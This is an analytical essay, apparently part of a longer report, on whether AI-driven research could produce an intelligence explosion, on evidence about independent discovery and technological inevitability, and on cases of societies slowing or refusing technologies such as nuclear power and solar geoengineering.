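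Machines whose numbers only kept pace with productivity could not sustain growth if b is 3, but they could accelerate it if b is 0.2, which is far below the threshold of 1. Suppose that b is 0.2, that machines took over all chip research today and that the first doubling took two years. The next would require 15 per cent more work but have twice as many workers, so it would take about 14 months. The times would keep shrinking by the same factor, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. In this simple model, the 18-fold rise in effort that sceptics like to cite is small enough to allow an explosion.

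AI software seems to lie near the border. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, which means that efficiency triples. They assume that research effort also roughly triples each year. If effort and efficiency grow at the same rate, b is 1.

### What the condition leaves out

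Nobody expects infinitely dense chips within five years, so the model must be missing something. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that such models usually describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. If A is the efficiency of AI software, doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many digital researchers but doesn't make them cleverer. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made the related objection that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists this objection among the arguments against a singularity. Ord answers that the model gives something like a lower bound, because digital researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

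Extra workers also help less if they can do only part of the job. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, each of which might use half the computing. If AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient. They expect AI to produce such "growth spurts", which end when the process it hasn't improved uses most of the computing.

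Another possible bottleneck is the computing power needed for experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. If ideas are useless until somebody tests them at scale, a million digital researchers may have to wait for the same chips. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, but the results were inconclusive.

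Some tests take a fixed time regardless of the tester's intelligence. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that choose hypotheses to test. An agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with β = 0.9 picks a productive one 91 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for an agent with β = 0.1, so the first is slightly less than five times as fast. The first agent can never be more than nine times as fast as the second, however rare productive hypotheses are. When each test took 100 times as long, even a perfect agent took about 95 times as long to finish.

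The ceiling of nine follows from how Luuk defined intelligence. His agents can choose between tests, but they can't invent a faster test or run a thousand at once. He also accepts that the limit is much weaker in purely digital work, including a good deal of AI research.

Ord makes a more general argument about time. For a quantity to reach infinity by a finite date, the feedback loop has to run infinitely many times before then, so the time each run takes must shrink towards zero. In the example of self-improving chips, the tenth doubling would take about five days, during which somebody would have to design a new generation of chips, build a factory for it and install the chips. If each run takes at least some minimum time, growth can be faster than exponential for a while but can never reach infinity. Ord finds it plausible that AI would move from exponential growth at human speed to much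 faster exponential growth at machine speed, and then level off.

He also warns that early measurements can't settle the matter. Growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after looks explosive, but if the pattern continued, it would follow the same kind of curve as Kurzweil's printed formula, which never reaches infinity. Conversely, growth that looks slow now may later speed up enough to make up for it. A measured b below 1 is therefore evidence for an explosion only within the range measured.

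### Complexity, national accounts and chess ratings

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011 that a singularity would need software as capable as the human mind, and that nobody could write it without a deep scientific understanding of how the mind works. They also argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge and new theory they need to go further. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake", and they did not expect a singularity by 2045.

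Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because its design has to fit into the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression. He also denied that software lags behind hardware. On one benchmark planning problem, better algorithms had produced a 43,000-fold speed-up over fifteen years, compared with a thousandfold speed-up from faster processors. The first reply is less convincing than the second, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The measured speed-up in software is the kind of evidence that Allen and Greaves had said was missing, though it came from a single problem.

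Engineers later built language models that can write and program by training large networks on text, without the theory of the mind that Allen and Greaves thought necessary or the brain scans that Kurzweil was relying on. Allen and Greaves's idea of a complexity brake held up better, since Bloom and colleagues later measured the steadily rising research effort that it implies.

In a paper first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in the national accounts. He argued that whether growth accelerates depends on how easily computing can substitute for other inputs. If it substitutes easily, companies will use cheap computers for more and more of production, and growth will accelerate. If not, people will spend a growing share of their income on things computers can't provide, which will hold growth back.

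Easy substitution should have effects such as faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for the owners of capital, and a rising share of computers and software in the capital stock. Most of Nordhaus's tests for a singularity failed. A few trends were consistent with one approaching, but at their current pace they would take about a century to produce it.

His data predate modern language models, so somebody should run the tests again. Early reports from businesses suggest the results would not yet change much. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But an acceleration might show up in national accounts very late, because AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without becoming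 much better at most paid work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration of this kind more likely in the near term than a broad one.

In a 2024 paper, the philosopher David Thorstad drew together many of these doubts: ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run out. He added that enormous gains in computing power have brought much smaller gains in performance. In chess, for example, the machines' computing power grew exponentially while their ratings rose in roughly a straight line.

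Ord's paper contains an answer to the chess example. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Linear growth in ratings is therefore exponential growth in odds, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either scale. Walsh had raised the same problem as an objection to the singularity, since growth that looks explosive on one measure of intelligence may look ordinary on another. The problem applies equally to critics who say that the returns are diminishing.

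Thorstad's other points are strong against the prediction that machines will become thousands of times more capable within weeks, because such growth requires b to stay low over a very long range. They are weaker against a prediction of a few years of unusually fast progress, which could happen before any of these limits has much effect.

### AI's part in AI research

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. But METR is running out of long enough tasks. In May 2026 it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the strongest system on its chart had already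 reached that point. Ord adds that the measure could go to infinity without an intelligence explosion, since this would only mean that a system had stopped making mistakes on the kind of tasks METR uses.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before, and was still rising at about 14 points a year in September 2026. If progress were increasingly driving itself, the rate should keep rising, but it seems to have increased once and then stayed about the same. This evidence is weak because progress that looks steady on this index might be accelerating on another scale.

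Neither measure separates AI's contribution from what people added. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff numbers at the leading companies recently grew two- to threefold a year. With that much growth in computing power and staff, progress could easily speed up without driving itself.

They therefore tried to isolate the loop. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training computation. In their model this happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

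1. the return to research, which is 1/b in the notation used above;
2. the response of research effort to AI capability;
3. the response of AI capability to more efficient algorithms.

They put the return to research at 1 and the response of capability to algorithms at 6.5. The remaining number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on Epoch's index has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

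To see how close AI has come to the threshold, they compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025. For Opus 4.8, they used the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff had reported in a survey about a similarly recent model. Spread over 16 points, that comes to 9 per cent a point. The total gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

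The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would amount to about 4 per cent per point. However, one estimate they list is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research is then about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculated. Effort may also be growing much faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI systems writing code internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

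In a note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors called the calibration very loose and wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". They did not find overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck. Forecasters have been more doubtful. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 per cent, that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029.

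Much of the direct evidence about AI's role in AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic reported the fourfold gain. It also reported that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and that its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in a comparison of research decisions. The hundredfold figure comes from OpenAI. Both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead, and lines of code measure activity rather than progress.

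Programmers can sincerely report that AI speeds up their work and be badly wrong. In a METR trial with the tools of early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but programmers may still judge their own speed just as poorly.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up caused by AI. This test differs from the one Cunningham and colleagues proposed. Research that ran at exactly twice its old speed forever would pass Anthropic's test even though it was not accelerating, and a loop that had only just become self-sustaining might fail it. A constant speed-up can also matter a great deal. Ord observes that if AI made research ten times as fast and never any faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

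The companies could settle some of this by publishing more. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much the companies spend on running AI systems for research, which they need for their model. They also suggest that a company give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare the results. That would be expensive, so they propose instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

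## Independent discovery as evidence of inevitability

Research statistics show how much effort an advance took, but not whether someone else would have made it if its inventor had died young. People who believe another inventor would have succeeded usually point to cases of multiple discovery, such as the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patent documents on 14 February 1876.

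### The lists

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas drew up the best-known early list of duplicate inventions and discoveries in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, one of the "great questions" Ogburn set himself was whether great men change the course of events independently of social forces. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, describes how he and Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks and found 148 duplicates. At least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once there were railways and electric motors.

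The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, after studying 264 multiple discoveries, or "multiples". He argued, in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that it is those made only once that are "requiring special explanation". Henry Cavendish, for instance, left many discoveries unpublished, and other people later made them again. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) noted that this hypothesis was itself a multiple, since many people, including Macaulay, Engels and Einstein, had hit on it.

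Merton was right that many duplicate discoveries go unrecorded. Kelly quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who dropped a set of questions when he saw other authors following the same line. But if every lone discoverer may have had rivals who gave up, hardly any evidence could count against Merton's hypothesis. The lists also don't give the total number of discoveries, and 264 multiples would be a large share of 1,000 discoveries but a tiny share of a million.

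Some famous multiples are also less independent than they look. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace were both English naturalists who had collected specimens in the tropics, and both thought of natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. Kelly suggests that somebody else would have found the theory if both had died early, but Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, whom he names as a possibility, died in 1829, before Darwin's voyage.

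### How often it happens

Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that measure independent discovery as a share of a known total. The oldest is a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom. In it, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. Clancy doubled this figure because he assumed the academics were, on average, halfway through their projects.

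| What researchers counted | What they treated as a duplicate | Share with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Academics' projects, 1966 | A rival had got there first, according to the scientist | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams worked separately on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
| New terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | More than one paper introduced the term in the same year | 5.6% |
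| US patents, about 1996–2012 | Two applicants claimed the same invention, and the patent office ruled on who was first | 0.02% |
| US patents, 1999–2007 | A later application failed because it was too similar | up to 8% in ten years |

The figure for evolutionary medicine is probably too high, because one author may have introduced a term in two papers. Clancy considers 2 to 3 per cent plausible for scientific papers.

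The two patent figures differ by a factor of 400. The lower one covers only disputes that reached an official decision. The higher one is a rough upper estimate that may include people who copied a patent and tried to hide the copying, but it leaves out inventors who searched the records, found the patent and gave up.

The rates also depend on how broadly a researcher defines an invention. Kelly mentions a history that names 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. He counts them all as inventors of the same thing because he considers the electric bulb inevitable, but not Edison's carbonised bamboo filament. A patent examiner would treat their bulbs as many different inventions. A broader definition than Kelly's, such as "a way to light a room", could also include the candle.

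Another difficulty is that rivals stop once they learn they have been beaten, so a duplicate usually appears only if both are nearly finished when the news gets out. Kelly reports that the gap between the first and last independent discoveries of the same thing has been shrinking for centuries, and takes this as evidence that discovery is becoming more synchronised. Faster news would produce the same pattern, because a scientist who would once have rediscovered something ten years later now reads about it instead.

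Kelly finds scientists' own impressions the most convincing evidence that duplication is common. In Hagstrom's survey, 63 per cent said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. But a scientist with a 2.5 per cent risk of being beaten on each project has a 64 per cent chance of being beaten at least once over forty projects. Most scientists could therefore have had this experience even if duplication is rare.

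### How many discoveries does nobody make?

No list of discoveries can include the ones that people missed. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price and the psychologist Dean Simonton approached this problem with the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent chance events coincide. Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Several hands land on some apples and none on others.

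If m is the average number of successes per possible discovery, the share of possible discoveries that exactly k people make is m^k × e^(−m)/k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Price's apples correspond to m = 1.

| | m = 1 | m = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes the discovery | 37% | 95% |
| One person makes it | 37% | 4.8% |
| Two or more people make it | 26% | 0.1% |
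| Multiples as a share of the discoveries made | 42% | 2.5% |

Simonton spent ten years collecting more than 1,400 cases of multiple independent discovery and found that a Poisson curve matched the relative numbers of discoveries with two, three, four or more discoverers. Kelly took this to mean that who discovers what is largely a matter of luck.

If m were 1, however, 42 per cent of all discoveries made would be multiples. In Hagstrom's survey and the protein data, the share is between 2 and 3 per cent, which requires an m of about 0.05. At that value, 95 per cent of possible discoveries go unmade during the period. Even if m were 1, more than a third would go unmade, which is awkward for anyone who thinks discoveries are inevitable.

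The 95 per cent figure applies only to the short period in which a duplicate can still appear, perhaps a year or two for a scientific paper, so somebody may make the missing discoveries later. It assumes that every success leaves a record. If rivals stop work when someone else gets there first, the true m is higher. It also assumes that scientists succeed independently of one another and that m is the same for every possible discovery, so that none is easier to make than another.

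A single m fits Merton's list badly. The list has 179 discoveries with two discoverers and 51 with three. A Poisson curve that matches those two numbers predicts about 0.25 discoveries with six discoverers, but Merton listed eight, plus three with more than six.

### Testing the model on 40 million articles

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for multiples in a database of more than 40 million journal articles. They used the D-index, which is meant to show whether a paper has replaced the work it built on. Later papers fall into three groups: those that cite the paper but none of its references, those that cite both, and those that cite only the references. The D-index is the size of the first group minus the second, divided by the total. If 80 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 100 cite only the references, the D-index is (80 − 20)/200, or 0.3.

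Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D-index above 0.2. They counted papers as multiples if the papers had replaced the same most-cited reference. For example, James Watson and Francis Crick proposed the double helix in 1953 and displaced a mistaken three-stranded model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey. Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling rejected the same model that year, so their paper counts as the same discovery.

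They then compared the number of discoverers per discovery with the Poisson curve. Their citation data, Merton's and Simonton's lists, and the protein data all contained far more discoveries with many discoverers than the curve predicts. They concluded that Merton's mathematics was wrong but that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

The evidence against the Poisson curve is good, because the same pattern appears in lists that don't use citations, but the evidence for inevitability is much weaker. The paper gives the example of light bulbs replacing candles, but gas lamps had also replaced candles, and few people would call a gas lamp and a light bulb the same invention. Papers that replace the same reference may also have drawn heavily on each other's work. Watson, for example, had seen one of Franklin and Gosling's X-ray photographs before he and Crick built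 their model. Li and colleagues also chose papers that were already famous, so they could not have found that most discoveries are multiples even if that were true.

The surplus probably arises because some discoveries attract far more searchers than others. Suppose that one possible discovery in a thousand is plainly important and is made independently three times on average, while each of the others is made 0.03 times on average. Then 95 per cent of the important discoveries are made at least once, and 80 per cent are made at least twice, but 97 per cent of the rest are never made. Only about 4 per cent of all the discoveries people make are multiples, so a low overall rate of multiples is compatible with near certainty that the most important discoveries will be made.

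Several of the studies that Clancy collected support the same conclusion. The most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins that several teams had worked out received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others.

Clancy also estimated how long the world might wait for a missed idea. If a scientist drops an idea and others have a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that it will still be unpublished after twenty years. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance each year, that figure falls to 12 per cent. He concluded that the main trunk of human knowledge, but not its branches and twigs, is fairly safe from accidents. He worried most about ideas whose importance nobody can see in advance, because few people look for them.

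### Scientists who could not read each other's work

War and secrecy provide a better test, because researchers who do not hear that someone else has made a discovery have no reason to stop pursuing it. After the First World War broke out, scientific journals reached enemy countries more than a year late, and the share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent. Clancy reports that the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike with each year of the war. If the next discoveries had been fixed, both sides should have kept making the same ones.

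During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up whole fields that Americans had hardly touched. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet colleague for help and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. But economists who studied the period found no clear sign that the quality of American mathematics changed much when the Soviet work became available. Perhaps both sides had already found the most important results, or those results had crossed the border anyway.

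Kelly gives a good counterexample from the Second World War. The historian Spencer Weart found that six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States had each worked out the "four-factor formula", which physicists use to calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself, though they wrote it differently and attached different importance to it. All of them had read about nuclear fission in 1939, before secrecy set in, so they knew what they needed to calculate. Isolated researchers seem to converge when they share a well-defined goal and to diverge when they are free to choose their problems.

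### The order of inventions on separate continents

Kelly gives three lines of evidence for inevitability, one of which is multiple discovery. Another is that measurable trends such as Moore's law hold steady despite attempts to shift them, although the chip industry worked to a shared timetable to keep that trend going. He also argues that technologies developed independently in a set order on ancient continents that had little or no contact. Kelly (2010) concludes that if history started again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order, a claim that the "tech tree" essay of 2025 repeats.

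The same discovery made on separate continents is much better evidence of inevitability than the same discovery made by two chemists who read the same journals. People in the Near East, China, Mexico and several other places took up farming independently within a few thousand years of each other, after a far longer time without it. That is hard to attribute to chance, though the warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age may have given them all the same opportunity.

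The order in which techniques appeared was less regular. In the Near East, people farmed for a long time before they made pottery, while in Japan hunters and gatherers made pots thousands of years before anyone farmed. Much of Africa south of the Sahara went from stone tools to iron without a bronze age in between. The order was the same everywhere when one technique needed another, as smelting needs a very hot fire. Pottery does not need farming, so people could take up either one first.

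### Inventions that came late

If inventions arrive soon after they become possible, there should be few that people could have made centuries earlier. The flying shuttle is one such invention. Weavers used to pass the shuttle through the threads by hand, so a cloth wider than a weaver's reach needed two people. In 1733 the Englishman John Kay patented a shuttle on small wheels that one weaver could send across the loom by jerking a cord. Making it took wood, string and a little metal, but no new science. Clothiers had been paying for the second weaver since the Middle Ages, so demand already existed.

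A defender can reply that something else must have been missing, such as a large enough market or a way to profit from a patent. That may be true, but the defender has to say what was missing and show that it arrived shortly before 1733.

Several people can also make the same invention or discovery long after it first became possible. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and hardly anyone noticed. In 1900 three botanists reported similar results within months of each other. Biologists could have been using the laws for 34 years by then, so the coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks that the discovery came as soon as science was ready for it. Merton thought duplicate discoveries were useful because a finding that nobody notices has to be made again before it can affect science.

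Repeated invention does not guarantee that people will use the result. On his blog, The Technium, Kelly distinguishes a trivial sense of "inevitable", in which people would invent a thing again, from a stronger one, in which it comes to dominate its field whatever billions of people choose. Independent invention is evidence only for the trivial sense. One of Kelly's examples is the picture phone. An artist sketched one in 1878 and the German post office demonstrated working models in 1938, but most people did without video calls until the twenty-first century.

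### Path dependence

If history started again, technology would differ to the extent that it depends on earlier accidents and choices, which is called path dependence. The economic historian Paul David (2000) used the term for processes that depend on chance events and cannot be reversed.

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy makes a case for strong path dependence and then limits it. Inventors often work by combining existing parts, and 100 parts can form 4,950 pairs or about 17 trillion sets of ten. Inventors can therefore try only a tiny fraction of the combinations, and chance partly determines which ones they try.

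Early success can then make an accident permanent. Snarkmarket's *Path-Dependence, Increasing Returns, and Technological Competition* (2009) quotes the economist Brian Arthur, who pointed out that many technologies improve as more people adopt them. Suppose two engines are equally good, and each sale of an engine pays for a small improvement to that engine. If the first buyer tosses a coin and every later buyer chooses the better engine, the coin toss determines which engine everybody uses. After a century of these improvements, the winner will be the superior engine, and engineers may consider its superiority obvious.

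But Clancy argues that most of those trillions of combinations may be useless. If only a few work well, inventors who start in different places may still end up with the same ones. The laws of nature are the same everywhere, and people can discover them by many routes. Human inventors can also look ahead, while biological evolution has to proceed by small changes, each of which must survive.

He concludes that path dependence is probably strong but limited. Policy and accident can greatly change the timing, order and details of technologies, but the major types will tend to appear eventually. This agrees with the evidence from multiples, in which the important and visible discoveries have many searchers and the rest have few. It also leaves governments more influence than the word "inevitable" suggests, because which design is built, and whether it arrives in this century or the next, can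 matter a great deal to the people who live with it.

### Whether anyone has to search

Merton himself thought that discoveries were inevitable only under certain conditions, which he described as "still poorly identified". Historians know who solved a problem, but seldom how many others tried and failed, so they cannot say how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely. He warned that if funding bodies tried to avoid waste by funding only one team per problem, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

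The Poisson model shows how large this effect could be. If a problem attracts enough scientists to produce three successes on average, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 95 per cent. If nine tenths of them leave and the average falls proportionally, from 3 to 0.3, the chance drops to 26 per cent, and if all of them leave, it drops to zero. The model takes the number of searchers as given. Every count of multiples does the same, because it includes only people who had already chosen to look.

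Multiples are therefore good evidence that people who search for the same thing with the same knowledge tend to find it. They also give some support to the pursuit claim, since important problems attract many people, and they show that stopping a single inventor would seldom achieve much. But Bell and Gray both wanted to patent a telephone, so their coincidence doesn't show what happens when a society decides against having a technology.

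## Civil technologies that were slowed or refused

The prevention claim holds that laws and norms can only delay a valuable technology. If so, every refusal should be either temporary or of a technology that was not worth having. Several civil technologies seem to be counterexamples, but a technology can go unbuilt for many reasons other than refusal.

### What counts as a refusal

A fair test of the claim needs a technology that someone could have built and benefited from, but gave up for reasons other than cost. A perpetual-motion machine does not qualify, because nobody can make one. Nor does a product that a firm drops because it would lose money, since that is an ordinary business decision.

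AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also requires in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* that the party that held back was worried about harm that would not fall directly on itself. A company that abandons a chemical because the chemical might burn down its own factory is acting out of self-interest, which the argument from competition already allows for. It is much harder to explain with that argument why a company would give up possible profit to protect strangers.

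### Missing records

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, argues that people underestimate how often others have refused a technology. They remember new weapons and failed treaties, while proposals that nobody carried out become footnotes or leave no public record. When a record survives, later readers tend to assume that the technology would never have worked, and that its inventors would have raced to build it if they had seen a chance.

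This bias could be large. Suppose people built 80 of 100 tempting technologies and refused the other 20. If historians notice 95 per cent of those built but only 10 per cent of those refused, they will record 76 that were built and two that were refused. Refusals will then seem to make up less than 3 per cent of cases instead of 20 per cent.

AI Impacts finds cases of refused technologies by brainstorming, asking other people and reading. Searching this way can show that refusals happen, but not how often, because nobody has counted the technologies that people could have refused but built anyway.

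Maas collected a long list of technologies that may have been slowed or refused. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Electric cars were as common as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s but soon lost market share, partly, he suggests, because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms in Japan for 250 years. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, a planned national computer network, and France abandoned its hovertrain. Many of his other examples are weapons.

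Most of the civil cases have ordinary explanations. Early electric cars had a short range, and petrol was cheap. Tokugawa Japan was mostly at peace and had little need of guns. The hovertrain could not run on existing railway tracks, and the sawmill investors were mistaken about the law rather than worried about sawmills. Maas accepts that high costs, doubts about whether a technology would work and bureaucratic infighting explain many of his cases, and he sees real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in only a few. But whatever its cause, the centuries-long delay to sawmills still counts against the claim that inventions arrive soon after they become possible.

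In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts studied three civil cases in enough detail to apply the test.

### Nuclear power

Many countries use nuclear power, but a single country can still do without it. Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) found that some countries have given up billions of dollars a year to do so.

Italy voted against nuclear power in two referendums. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, between 70 and 80 per cent of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three questions, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 called this a mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, and planned new reactors. In 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan. Over the 21 years to 2008, €50 billion is about €2.4 billion a year, somewhat more than the €1.8 billion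 a year that AI Impacts gives. Both figures depend on an estimate by politicians who wanted to build reactors.

Germany passes the test more clearly, because it closed reactors that already worked, so neither feasibility nor the cost of construction was in doubt. Angela Merkel's government decided on the closures after the Fukushima accident, and the last plants shut in April 2023. AI Impacts cites economists who estimated that closing half of the plants added $1.6 billion a year to the cost of producing electricity, caused $1.8 billion a year in damage from extra carbon emissions, and led to 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. They valued the reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk at about $0.2 billion a year. Germany fits AI Impacts' further condition less well, because German voters were afraid for themselves as well as for others.

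The United States never banned nuclear power, but its safety regulator kept adding rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Of the reactors begun after 1978, the country has completed only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. AI Impacts estimates that if reactors were cheaper to build, moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion and about 20,000 lives a year, while replacing natural gas instead would save about 2,000 lives and hardly any money. Coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity by 2022, so the coal estimate assumes that nuclear power replaces all coal power.

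Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, argues that opposition helped make nuclear power expensive in the United States, which would make the country's turn away from it partly a refusal rather than simply a response to cost. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of a new plant by a constant fraction. If that fraction were 20 per cent, three doublings would cut the cost roughly in half. From about 1970, regulations and protests led companies to build fewer plants, so they learned less about building them cheaply. However, construction costs rose in most countries after 1970, with South Korea the main exception, so American rules can explain only part of the increase.

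Some countries are now reversing their decisions to give up nuclear power. On 23 September 2026, Italy's Senate voted 81 to 51 for a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power. The energy minister said this completed a process begun three years earlier, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026). The law does not authorise any reactors. Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that construction is still years away and that Italy has no permanent store for the waste from its old plants. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, but Taiwan closed its last reactor in the same month.

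In the United States, the main new source of demand is the AI industry, which needs electricity for data centres. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) says the resulting efforts to speed up nuclear projects raise serious safety concerns. Even with faster licensing, these projects would need a new fuel that, according to The Capitol Forum's *Nuclear Won’t Save the AI Buildout*, is not yet available on a commercial scale in the country. It also notes that a single accident or cost overrun could set the industry back.

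Germany still refuses to generate nuclear power, but Italy's refusal now looks like a very long delay. Both countries have kept using some nuclear electricity because they can import it. Italy became one of Europe's largest importers of nuclear power from its neighbours, so its refusal cost much less than it would have if France had refused too.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, usually with fine particles that aircraft would release into the stratosphere. Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and the benefit to the world at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. The particles might damage the ozone layer or shift rainfall, and the world might come to depend on them. Heninger considers these risks much smaller than those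 of unchecked warming, but nobody has done the outdoor experiments that would test this, so the feasibility of geoengineering is less certain than that of a nuclear plant.

Climate scientists were the main group that refused to pursue solar geoengineering, and they began by avoiding research on it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the proposal to 1974. Publishing on it was taboo for the next three decades, and only one or two papers appeared each year just before 2006. That year Paul Crutzen, a chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, published an article in favour of research. By 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

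Outdoor geoengineering experiments have met more resistance. A British team cancelled a balloon test in 2012 amid disputes over a patent and over who should regulate such work. Harvard researchers called off a flight over Sweden in 2021 after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and they abandoned the project in 2024. AI Impacts says that most climate scientists oppose geoengineering and that public funding bodies tend to follow their advice. Korzekwa points out that the opposition is partly circular, because opponents object to experiments on the grounds that geoengineering hasn't been shown to be safe, which can't be done without experiments.

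Private companies have since tried to go ahead without the scientists' approval. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 and sold "cooling credits" to pay for more. The Mexican government responded in January 2023 by announcing a ban on such experiments. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024 and Florida in 2025. Some supporters of these laws believed that aircraft were already secretly spraying chemicals. In October 2025 Stardust, a company founded by former Israeli government scientists, announced that it had raised $60 million to develop its own particles. Public funding is also growing. In 2025 a British government agency agreed to pay for several small outdoor experiments, though none would release particles into the stratosphere.

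The taboo on research has clearly broken down. Governments still do not use the technology, but this is weak evidence that they could refuse it for long, because they have lost little by waiting so far. The particles would start to cool the planet within months or a few years, and the worst damage from warming is still to come, so a government can wait and still act later. It will face a harder choice if a few very hot years start to ruin its harvests. A government that used the technology could also impose the results on everyone else, which is why Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats geoengineering as a matter of "planetary security".

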